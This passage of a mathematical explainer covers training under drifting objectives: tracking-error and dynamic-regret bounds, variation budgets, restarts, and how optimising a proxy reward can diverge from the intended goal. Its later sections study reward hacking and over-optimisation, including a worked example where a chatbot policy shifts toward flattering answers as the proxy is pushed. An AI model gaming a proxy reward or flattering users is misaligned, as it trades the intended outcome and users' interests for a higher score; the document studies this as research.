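- (L/μ) × log(D/ℰ) + 1/(μγ⋆) with the staged schedule

where D is the squared starting distance and ℰ is the lowest value of the noise and drift terms combined. The staged schedule covers the starting distance at the fast rate and pays for the small step size only once. Its running time has almost the same form as the best known result for a fixed loss, with ℰ in place of the accuracy that the user wants. With a fixed loss, the user can choose any accuracy and wait longer for it. With a moving loss, ℰ is the limit, and waiting longer doesn't help.

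### Whether another method could do better

The lag of Δ/(μγ) is for plain gradient descent with a constant step size, so a better method might reduce it. In *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020) prove a lower bound on the long-run tracking error for a general class of methods that use only gradients, so these methods can't avoid some lag even without noise. They also give a method that reaches this bound up to a constant factor.

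Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, obtains a similar limit with noise. The result covers one parameter, normally distributed noise and any path of the minimum whose squared movements sum to at most a given amount. Over a wide range of such amounts, which includes 1,000 steps of the example above, no estimator can guarantee a total squared error that grows more slowly than that of gradient descent with a well-chosen constant step size. This holds even for an estimator that can use all the later observations. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 8,192. They establish how the error grows with the noise, the drift and the length of the run, but another method might still cut the error several times over.

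Choosing the best step size requires knowing Δ and σ, but developers may know neither during training. Khodadadian proposes running several copies with different step sizes and combining their estimates, giving more weight to the copies that have recently been accurate. The combination does nearly as well as the best copy, but judging accuracy requires a separate, unbiased observation of where the minimum currently is.

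Many training programs also use momentum, which adds a fraction β (commonly 0.9) of the previous step to each new one. Momentum smooths noise, but it also carries old gradients forward. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove that the upper bound on tracking error grows as β approaches 1. They also prove a lower bound showing that a method with strong momentum must trail some drifting minima for a while, however well it is tuned. In their experiments, which ranged from simple quadratic losses to a small neural network, momentum methods tracked the minimum less closely when drift was faster or momentum was stronger.

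These theorems describe the worst case, and steady drift is easier to follow. In the one-parameter example, momentum with β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.0072 gives a mean squared error of 0.055, about the same as the best result without momentum. After a sudden jump, however, momentum removes only about 5% of the remaining distance per step on average and overshoots the new minimum, while plain gradient descent with γ = 0.072 removes about 7% per step.

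The limits also apply only when nobody knows where the minimum will go next. If we knew that it moves up by 0.01 per step, we could add 0.01 to x after every update. The lag would disappear, and steps of 1/t would work again. Dupač modified Robbins and Monro's procedure to track an optimum whose position is a linear, or nearly linear, function of time. Developers may know when they will replace a reward model, but they rarely know how the replacement will move the optimum.

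### What the bound assumes

The bound requires unbiased gradient estimates, meaning their errors average to zero. If every estimate in the example were too high by 0.5, the parameter would trail a point 0.5 below the true minimum, and at γ = 0.072 the mean squared error would rise from 0.057 to 0.45. Changing the step size cannot remove this extra error. A bias that shrinks as the parameters approach their target adds less error, and Cutler and colleagues extend their bound to one such case, in which the model influences the data.

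Errors can also persist for several steps even if they average out to zero. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the noise term in Khodadadian's bound triples. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the noise term grows 19-fold. The best step size is then smaller, which increases the lag.

The drift must also be bounded. If the minimum keeps speeding up, so that no fixed Δ bounds its drift over the whole run, the lag keeps growing too. A single large jump is less serious because its effect fades, as the effect of the starting distance does. Researchers usually assume bounded drift, but *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) derives it from a more basic assumption, for a loss that averages over all the data received so far. Cutler and colleagues show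 that if the regulariser stays the same, a single change in the loss moves the minimum by at most 1/μ times the size of the new loss's gradient at the old minimum. For example, replacing ½(x − 3)² with ½(x − 5)² gives a gradient of −2 at x = 3, and since μ = 1, the minimum can have moved by at most 2.

Even when drift is bounded, a bound on the average error allows some runs to go much worse. Developers usually train a large model only once, and they can't repeat the changes in people's preferences that happened during training. Cutler and colleagues therefore prove a bound for single runs, which requires large gradient noise and large movements of the minimum to be very rare. For this bound to hold with 99% probability at a given step, its noise and drift terms must be about 5.6 times as large as those in the average bound, apart from constant factors.

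Strong convexity is the hardest premise to do without. It guarantees that the gradient grows as the parameters fall behind, so they eventually move as fast as the minimum. Suppose instead that the loss equals ½(x − mₜ)² within a distance of 1 from the minimum and continues outside as straight lines of slope ±1. This loss is still convex and smooth, but its gradient never exceeds 1 in size. With γ = 0.005 and no noise, x moves by at most 0.005 per step while the minimum moves by 0.01, so the gap grows forever. On the original quadratic loss, the lag would settle at 2.

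Adding a small multiple of x² to the loss restores strong convexity, but it also moves the minimum. *Optimization and Learning with Information Streams* (2019) finds this trade-off often worthwhile for problems with constraints when the shift is small compared with the drift and the gradient errors. But the shift can be large. If we add 0.05x² to the loss with the straight sides, the new minimum is at 9.09 when mₜ is 10. Once mₜ passes 11, the new minimum stays at 10, however far mₜ goes. Gradient descent would then follow the new minimum closely while the original one moved further away.

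A neural network's loss is not convex and may have many minimisers, or none near the current parameters, so distance to a single minimiser is not a useful measure of success.

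## How much change a whole training run can absorb

We can add up how much the loss at each step of the run exceeds the lowest loss possible at that step, instead of measuring the distance to a minimiser.

### Dynamic and static regret

For a run of T steps, dynamic regret is

Σ [fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ⋆)]

where xₜ⋆ minimises fₜ. It compares the run with an imaginary optimiser that knows every loss in advance and picks the best parameters each time. Static regret uses an easier benchmark, the best single setting that someone could have chosen in hindsight and kept throughout:

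Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

In an example from Besbes and colleagues, the loss is x² for the first half of the run and x² − 2x for the second, so the minimum moves from x = 0 to x = 1. The best fixed value is x = ½, where the loss is ¼ above the minimum at every step. Staying there for all T steps gives a static regret of zero but a dynamic regret of T/4.

Low static regret is easier to guarantee. For convex losses over a bounded range of parameters, gradient descent with a suitable step size keeps static regret to order √T however the losses change, so the regret per step tends to zero. But if the losses change a lot, even the best single setting may be poor. Static regret suits a run that draws its losses from a fixed mixture, because the aim is to do well on the average loss. Dynamic regret is the better measure when a corrected reward model replaces a flawed one, because the average of the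 two rarely matters.

Averaging the loss over only recent steps can also hide failure. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) considers a loss that alternates between Mx and −Mx for x between −1 and 1. Over any even number of steps, the average loss is zero everywhere, so a parameter that stays at 0 looks settled even though its dynamic regret grows by M at every step.

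### The variation budget

If the losses can change without limit, no method can keep dynamic regret low. Besbes and colleagues therefore assume a variation budget V_T, which caps the total change over the run:

Σ maxₓ |fₜ(x) − fₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ V_T

The maximum covers all permitted parameters. In the example above, the switch changes the loss by 2|x|, which is at most 4 if x can range from −1 to 2. A budget of 4 is then enough however long the run lasts.

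The budget doesn't restrict when the change happens. For the loss ½x² − bx + 1, with x and b between 0 and 1, each change in b uses at most as much of the budget as the distance b moves. One jump of ½ and 5,000 moves of 0.0001 in the same direction both use a budget of ½. The minimum, at x = b, can also keep moving without ever settling. If b moves by 1/√t at step t, the total change over T steps grows only like √T.

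Harmless changes also count against the budget. Adding 10 to the loss uses 10 units, although no gradient changes. Hallak's proof avoids this by subtracting from each loss its value at one fixed setting, which cancels any added constant.

### When average loss can approach the best possible

Besbes and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, how well a method can do depends on how fast V_T grows. If V_T grows more slowly than T, some methods bring their average loss as close as we like to the lowest possible average, given a long enough run. If V_T grows in proportion to T, every method has some sequence of losses on which its dynamic regret also grows in proportion to T. Similarly, the tracking-error bound includes an error that never shrinks under steady drift.

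They also found how fast regret must grow when the optimiser receives noisy gradients. The table leaves out constant factors, and its last column uses T = 10,000 and V_T = 1.

| Losses | Regret, fixed loss | Regret, changing loss | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly convex | log T | √(V_T T) | 9 → 100 |
| Convex | √T | V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 100 → 464 |

When the losses change during training, the regret per step is of order √(V_T/T) in the strongly convex case and (V_T/T)^(1/3) in the convex case, where V_T/T is the average change per step. To halve the regret per step, the average change must fall to a quarter of its size in the strongly convex case and to an eighth in the convex case.

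A total change of 1 is harmful because its timing is unpredictable. The proof for convex losses uses two losses that slope gently in opposite directions over most of the range from 0 to 1. A coin toss picks one of them at the start of each block of steps. If T = 10,000, V_T = 1 and the gradient noise has a variance of 1, the blocks last about 370 steps and the slopes are 0.037 and −0.037. Even after a whole block, the average of the noisy gradients has a standard error of 0.05, so no method can reliably identify the current loss before the next toss.

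A small enough total change does not affect the rates. For 10,000 steps, again ignoring constants, the rates for changing and fixed losses meet when the total change is about 0.01 in both cases. The upper bounds also hold if an adversary picks each new loss after seeing the parameters, as long as the total change stays within the budget.

### Restarts and forgetting

Besbes and colleagues reach these rates by dividing the run into batches of B steps. Within each batch, they run ordinary gradient descent as if the loss were fixed, then restart the descent for the next batch.

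The total regret has two parts. The first is the static regret within each batch, which is of order √B for gradient descent on convex losses. Over about T/B batches, this adds up to about T/√B. The second part arises because static regret compares each batch with a single setting, while the best setting may move. If the losses change by at most v within a batch, the loss of the setting that was best at the start stays within 2v of the lowest loss, because it can rise by v while another setting's loss falls by v. Summed over all steps, this second part is at most 2B·V_T.

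For T = 10,000 and V_T = 1, and without constant factors, the costs are:

| Steps per batch | Cost of learning, T/√B | Cost of change, B·V_T | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,162 | 10 | 3,172 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 464 | 464 | 464 | 928 |
| 2,000 | 224 | 2,000 | 2,224 |
| 10,000 (no restart) | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

A batch length of (T/V_T)^(2/3) makes the two sources of regret equal. The best batches are shorter for strongly convex losses, because gradient descent converges faster on each loss.

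Forgetting helps because old gradients come from losses that no longer apply. A restart can keep the parameters, with the next batch beginning one gradient step from where the last one ended. If the step sizes shrink within each batch, the restart makes them large again.

Besbes and colleagues prove that gradient descent without restarts achieves the same rate for convex losses if its step size is constant and proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3). A budget eight times as large therefore requires steps twice as large. In most of their simulations, restarting did at least as well as fixed step sizes. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) describes a method for choosing actions when rewards are uncertain. It discards old observations more gradually than restarts do, by fitting its estimates only to a sliding window of recent observations and dropping the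 oldest one at each step.

### When nobody knows the budget

The best batch length depends on V_T, which developers would have to guess before the run. Suppose they plan for a total change of 1 over 10,000 steps, and so restart every 464 steps, but the actual change is 10. Regret would then be on the order of 4,600, compared with 1,000 for the right batch length. Besbes and colleagues left open whether a method could do nearly as well without knowing V_T.

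Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, proves that one can, at least when the optimiser receives noisy values of the objective instead of noisy gradients. The method builds on Wei and Luo's 2021 framework. It runs copies of a gradient method over periods of many different lengths, and each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the highest reward available. The method restarts if a copy's reward is clearly above the current estimate, since the best reward must then have risen, or if the rewards fall clearly short of the estimates, since the old estimates then no longer apply.

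For smooth, strongly concave rewards, Wang's method achieves regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate with this kind of feedback. The proof doesn't cover the noisy-gradient rates in the table above.

### Losses that are not convex

Finding the lowest loss at each step is intractable for general non-convex losses, so we can't expect a training method to guarantee low dynamic regret. *Multi-Point Bandit Algorithms for Nonstationary Online Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) instead measures performance by the sum of the squared gradient sizes. The telescoping argument used for a fixed loss also gives a bound on this sum, with one extra term.

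Suppose every fₜ is L-smooth, the gradient estimates are correct on average with an error variance of at most σ², and the step size γ is at most 1/L. One step on fₜ then satisfies the descent inequality

E fₜ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ E fₜ(xₜ) − (γ/2) E‖∇fₜ(xₜ)‖² + Lγ²σ²/2

The gradient term is the progress that the step makes, and the last term is the damage that noise can do. For a fixed loss, *Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2016) sums an inequality of this kind over the run. When the loss changes after the step, let vₜ be the most by which it can rise at any setting. Then

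E fₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁) ≤ E fₜ(xₜ) − (γ/2) E‖∇fₜ(xₜ)‖² + Lγ²σ²/2 + vₜ

The left side is now the starting value for the next step, so the middle terms cancel again. Let f_inf be a number that no loss ever falls below. Summing over T steps gives

(γ/2) Σ E‖∇fₜ(xₜ)‖² ≤ f₁(x₁) − f_inf + V_T + TLγ²σ²/2

and multiplying by 2/(γT) gives

average of E‖∇fₜ(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f₁(x₁) − f_inf + V_T)/(γT) + Lγσ²

A total change of 2 therefore weakens the guarantee exactly as much as starting with a loss that is 2 higher.

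If L = σ = 1 and the loss changes by 0.0002 per step, the bound approaches 0.0004/γ + γ over a long run, as the effect of the starting loss fades. This is smallest at γ = 0.02, where it equals 0.04, or a typical gradient size of 0.2. Longer training cannot lower this floor. The floor is proportional to the square root of the change per step, so revising the objective at a quarter of the speed would halve it. With exact gradients, developers could use γ = 1 and the floor would be only 0.0004, so most of the 0.04 floor comes from the combination of noise and change.

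Hallak's bound for non-convex losses uses the same telescoping argument with exact gradients, but limits the total change in the gradients instead of the loss. Hallak also studies a method that takes steps on each loss until the gradient is small before moving to the next. Suppose there are T = 10,000 losses and the total gradient change is of order √T, or 100. Ignoring constant factors, the average gradient size is about 0.1 with one step per loss and 0.01 with many steps per loss, but the second method may need around 100 million steps instead of 10,000.

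### Change where the parameters go

If change is measured as the largest difference in loss over all possible parameters, even a simple change can be infinite. Replacing (x − 3)² with (x − 5)² changes the loss by |16 − 4x|, which has no upper limit. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by keeping the parameters in a bounded set, and for strongly convex losses they measure change only in the region spanned by the minimisers.

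The non-convex derivation needs even less. The change enters only as fₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁) − fₜ(xₜ₊₁), so it matters only at settings the parameters visit. If x is at 3 when the minimum jumps to 5, the change that counts is 4. A change that lowers the loss at a visited setting reduces the total.

Measured this way, the bound can be fairly tight. In the earlier example, the minimum of ½(x − mₜ)² moves by 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.072, once the lag has settled, each move raises the loss at x by about 0.0013 on average. The bound on the average squared gradient is then 0.11, about twice the true value of 0.057.

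The drawback is that nobody knows in advance where the parameters will go. Two reward models may agree closely on ordinary answers but disagree sharply on strange ones, and this disagreement doesn't matter until training leads the policy to produce strange answers.

### A switch, shrinking revisions and steady drift

Three patterns of change can add up to the same total, about 2, over 10,000 steps but to different totals in longer runs. The first is a single switch that changes the loss by 2. The second is a series of shrinking revisions that change the loss by 0.01/√t at step t. The third is a constant drift of 0.0002 per step that never stops. The table gives the non-convex bound with L = σ = 1, a starting loss 1 above f_inf, and the best constant step size for each entry.

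| Pattern | V_T after 10,000 steps | Bound | V_T after 1,000,000 steps | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Single switch | 2 | 0.049 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Shrinking revisions | 2 | 0.049 | 20 | 0.013 |
| Steady drift | 2 | 0.049 | 200 | 0.040 |

If the loss switches once, the convergence bound falls with longer training at the same rate as for a fixed loss. If the loss keeps changing by smaller and smaller amounts, the bound falls more slowly. If the loss drifts steadily, a hundred times as much training lowers the bound by less than a fifth.

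All of these figures are averages over the run, but developers usually release the final model. Switching objectives ten steps before the end has little effect on the average, but it leaves a model that has trained almost entirely on the old objective. If revisions stop well before training ends, the model has time to adapt, even if they change the objective more in total than the late switch does.

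### What developers can measure

These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, and Besbes and colleagues list finding the constants as an open problem. For convex losses with 10,000 steps, a total change of 1 and normally distributed noise of variance 1, their proofs give a lower bound of about 2 on the lowest achievable regret and an upper bound of more than 1,800. In their simulations with noisy gradients, the regret was between 0.05 and 0.94 times √T, but those were small synthetic problems. The bounds are harder to apply to a language model because L can vary across its parameter space and training doesn't require anyone to measure it.

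The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how large the gradient or the regret will be in a particular run. They are more useful for comparing schedules, which mainly requires an estimate of how much the objective changes. In RLHF, if the reward model changes but β, the reference policy and the prompts stay fixed, the KL penalty cancels, and the objective changes by the average difference between the two reward models' scores on the policy's outputs. Developers can estimate this average by scoring a sample of outputs with both models. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 1,000 independent outputs gives a standard error of about 0.03.

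Suppose developers retrain the reward model every 1,000 steps, and each new version lowers the current policy's average score by 0.2. The change then averages 0.0002 per step, the same rate as in the non-convex example. Developers can also estimate σ by comparing gradients from separate batches of data.

Scoring one fixed sample with every version of the reward model makes the differences comparable across the run, but a sample that represented the policy well at the start can understate later changes. When the chatbot's developers lower the score for flattery from 3 to 0, the average score drops by 0.3 on a sample from the reference policy, where 10% of answers are flattering, and by 1.35 on a sample from the trained policy, where 45% are. For a policy that always flattered, it would drop by 3.

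Chen, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures*, show how much the guarantees weaken when only the average change in the loss across the parameter range is limited. A large change in a small region barely affects this average, but the minimum may lie in that region. For strongly convex losses with noisy gradients, if the loss changes by at most 0.0001 per step at any parameter setting, the best achievable regret is of order 0.01 per step. If 0.0001 limits only the average change, the best achievable regret per step is of order 0.025 with one parameter and 0.27 with ten.

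## Converging on a proxy while moving away from the intended goal

Tracking error and regret measure how well a run does on the proxy. To relate a run to what the designers want, let g be the parameter setting that is best for the intended objective and xₜ⋆ the setting that is best for the proxy at step t. Then

xₜ − g = (xₜ − xₜ⋆) + (xₜ⋆ − g)

The distance from the current parameters to g is therefore at most the tracking error plus the proxy gap, which is the distance between the two optima. Convergence theorems bound only the tracking error. The proxy gap depends on what the designers chose to measure, and more training does not change it.

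Suppose the loss is (x − 3)² again, starting at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, but the designers want x = 2. The parameter is at 2.02 after five steps and 2.97 after twenty. The tracking error shrinks at every step, from 3 to 0.03. The distance to the goal shrinks from 2 to 0.02 over the first five steps, then grows towards 1.

Correcting the proxy doesn't help immediately either. If the developers move its minimum from 3 to 2.2 after x has settled at 3, the proxy gap falls from 1 to 0.2, but the tracking error rises from 0 to 0.8. x is still 1 away from the goal, and only further training brings it closer.

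For a language model, we can instead measure how much less intended reward the current policy earns than the best possible policy would. This shortfall is also the sum of two parts. The first is the shortfall of the policy that is optimal for the proxy, and the second is that policy's intended reward minus the current policy's. The second part can be negative, because a partly trained policy may earn more intended reward than the proxy-optimal one.

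### Unhackable proxies

The proxy gap would matter much less if improving on the proxy could never reduce the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable. In their cleaning example, the proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not.

The robot can also choose at random which rooms to clean. If it cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

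With random choices allowed, only a constant reward or an identical ranking avoids such reversals, because a policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. We can treat these frequencies as a point in space and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Scale both arrows to length 1, and call them u for the proxy and v for the true reward, with an angle θ between them. A policy that can randomise can shift its frequencies slightly in the direction u − v. Per unit of that vector, the proxy changes by

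u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ

and the true reward changes by

v · (u − v) = −(1 − cos θ)

The proxy rises while the true reward falls unless θ is zero, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically. A constant reward has no direction, so it can't produce this reversal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when considering only policies that already do well on the proxy. But if the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards exists. A language model has no such list because its probabilities vary continuously. Training does find harmful improvements in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

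### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human judges because measuring it takes so many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

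The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the initial policy fitted the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty here. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

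Setting the derivative a − b log d − b to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| KL from the initial policy | d | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

Stopping somewhat too early loses little of the gain, since a KL of 4 already gives 96% of the maximum. By a KL of 54.6, the whole gain is gone. Reducing b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL of 20. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

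Random noise in the reward model cannot by itself explain the fall, at least if the noise is normally distributed. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normal. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of true reward on average, however high the score, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

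In their experiments, adding a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the curve itself, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The experiments also leave out the error that arises when human judges choose something other than what they want.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to reference answers. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Higher reward model accuracy on held-out data does not guarantee better results in training either. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in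 the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before judging do better in validation tests than those that only output an answer, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the initial policy then cannot exceed

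σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K is enough to pick the best of about eᴷ responses, but M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest.

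If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond 13.3 doesn't raise the bound further. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that the true reward falls when the policy exceeds that budget.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gain followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but log M fitted nearly as well and occasionally slightly better. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it remains open whether gradient training reaches the same best gains.

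### Why the intended reward rises first

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimized for a proxy. The state-action frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Away from the sides, moving in the proxy's direction raises the proxy fastest, and it also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and run along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

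For example, suppose the chatbot has three possible answers:

| Answer | Proxy score | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 3 | 1 |
| Plain | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled | −2 | 0 |

The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, so the intended reward and the proxy score both average 1. The proxy scores of the flattering, plain and garbled answers differ from that average by 2, 1 and −3, and the direction that raises the proxy fastest changes their probabilities in these proportions. When the garbled answers disappear, 5/9 of the answers are flattering and 4/9 are plain, and the intended reward has risen to 1.44. After that, the proxy can rise only if flattering answers replace plain ones. At the proxy's optimum, every answer is flattering and the intended reward is back to 1.

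Both objectives penalise garbled answers, so the proxy was useful while there were still some to remove. Once they were gone, the only choice left was between answers that the two objectives rank differently. A KL penalty towards the initial policy gives a smoother version of the same path. As β falls, the intended reward at the optimum rises to a peak of about 1.31 near β = 1.8, then declines towards 1.

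Reaching a side doesn't always make the intended reward decline. If the flattering answer were really worth 3, the intended reward would keep rising to the end. A decline is less likely when the angle between the arrows is small, and becomes more likely later in training, as the path turns further from the proxy's arrow.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated pairs of random reward functions and blended them to get proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

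### What early stopping needs to know

The geometry also gives a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a policy change cannot lower any possible true reward within that angle of the proxy if the proxy gain per unit of distance moved is at least sin θ times the steepest possible gain. Training should stop at the first step whose gain falls below this threshold.

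In the chatbot example, the angle is 41°, so the threshold is 65% of the steepest gain. The first stretch, which removes garbled answers, has the steepest possible gain, so it exceeds the threshold. The second stretch gains 19% as much per unit of distance, so training stops at the corner, where the intended reward is 1.44. To continue safely, developers would need to know that the angle was below 11°.

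The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment and the training method. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. If the proxy's scores in the example were exactly right but the developers could rule out only angles above 41°, they would stop at a reward of 2.56 when 3 was available.

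If the estimate of θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as much as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by having experts evaluate the true reward directly. The rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

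If developers revise the proxy during training, θ has to hold for every version. Each step that passes the test is still safe, because the theorem compares two policies under a single proxy. However, the first failed step may no longer be the right place to stop for good, because training may be able to continue safely in a new direction under the revised proxy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

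The angle treats the proxy's errors as one quantity, although individual errors can have very different effects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify them by whether they slow down or speed up the growth of the true reward. They analyse a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and trains on exact gradients. Each response has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. If the responses share no features, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

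π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

where the average is over the current policy's responses. A response's logit therefore rises if its score is above average, and it rises faster if the response is already common.

| Error in the proxy | Condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A bad response scores above average but below the best one | It starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on it |
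| A response has the wrong score, but one below average | It is not the best response | Usually benign |
| A very unlikely response has the wrong score | It stays unlikely | Benign |
| A mediocre response scores low | It starts out more likely than the best one | Beneficial: training avoids stalling on it |

Surprisingly, an error in the proxy can help training reach the best response. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. Under the correct rewards, the average score is −0.44. The logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.014 and that of the mediocre one at 0.37, so the mediocre response becomes more common and the best one rarer. Once nearly all responses are mediocre, the gradient almost vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts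 out rare enough. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, and training moves towards it from the start.

A similar effect appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

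So far, the classification is only modestly useful for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and compared the gains with a measure of accuracy that ignores errors on below-average responses. This measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

The effect of a scoring error can reverse during training because it depends on the policy's average score. Suppose a bad response wrongly scores 0.5. Training makes that response more likely while the average is −0.44, but less likely once the average exceeds 0.5.

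A change of objective can also make an error matter more. An error on a response with a probability of 0.01% has almost no effect. If a different reward term, or an earlier version of the reward model, raises that probability to 10%, the error pushes the response's logit a thousand times as hard for the same gap between its score and the average. Even if the objective stays fixed, the theorem guarantees that such an error stays harmless over a longer run only if the response's starting probability is exponentially smaller. An error that did no damage in the first thousand steps may therefore still need correcting.

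### A lag that protects or harms

In this example, the proxy moves while the goal stays still. The intended minimum is at 0, and the proxy's loss is ½(x − m)². In the first case, x and m both start at 0, and m drifts to 1 in 100 steps of 0.01. In the second, both start at 1, and the developers correct the proxy by moving m to 0 at the same speed. There is no noise.

| Step size | Tracking error after 100 steps | Distance to goal, proxy drifted away | Distance to goal, proxy corrected |
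| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The tracking error is the same whether the proxy drifts away from the goal or the developers correct it, because gradient descent uses only the proxy. Lagging behind a drifting proxy keeps x closer to the goal, so the slowest learner does best, but lagging behind a corrected proxy leaves x further from the goal, so the slowest learner does worst. Choosing a step size to minimise tracking error therefore makes sense only if following the proxy brings x closer to the goal.

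The protection from lag is also temporary. If the proxy stops drifting at 1, a run with a step size of 0.05 closes most of the remaining distance in another 50 steps, reaching 0.98. Developers who rely on slow learning to limit the damage from a bad revision have to notice the problem before the parameters catch up.

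## Switching and reweighting flawed objectives

Slow learning protects a model from a bad proxy only until the parameters catch up, so developers might try to replace the proxy before they do. The 2026 forum post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* explains the idea through Goodhart's law. Intensive training on any one objective produces behaviour that fits it too closely, and fast enough switching removes this behaviour before it has fully developed. As an argument that frequent switching prevents reward hacking, the idea needs four premises:

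- Exploiting a flaw in a proxy takes many steps of uninterrupted training.
- Developers switch to another proxy before the exploit has developed.
- The new proxy doesn't share the flaw.
- Nothing in the input reveals which proxy is in force.

### Alternating between two proxies

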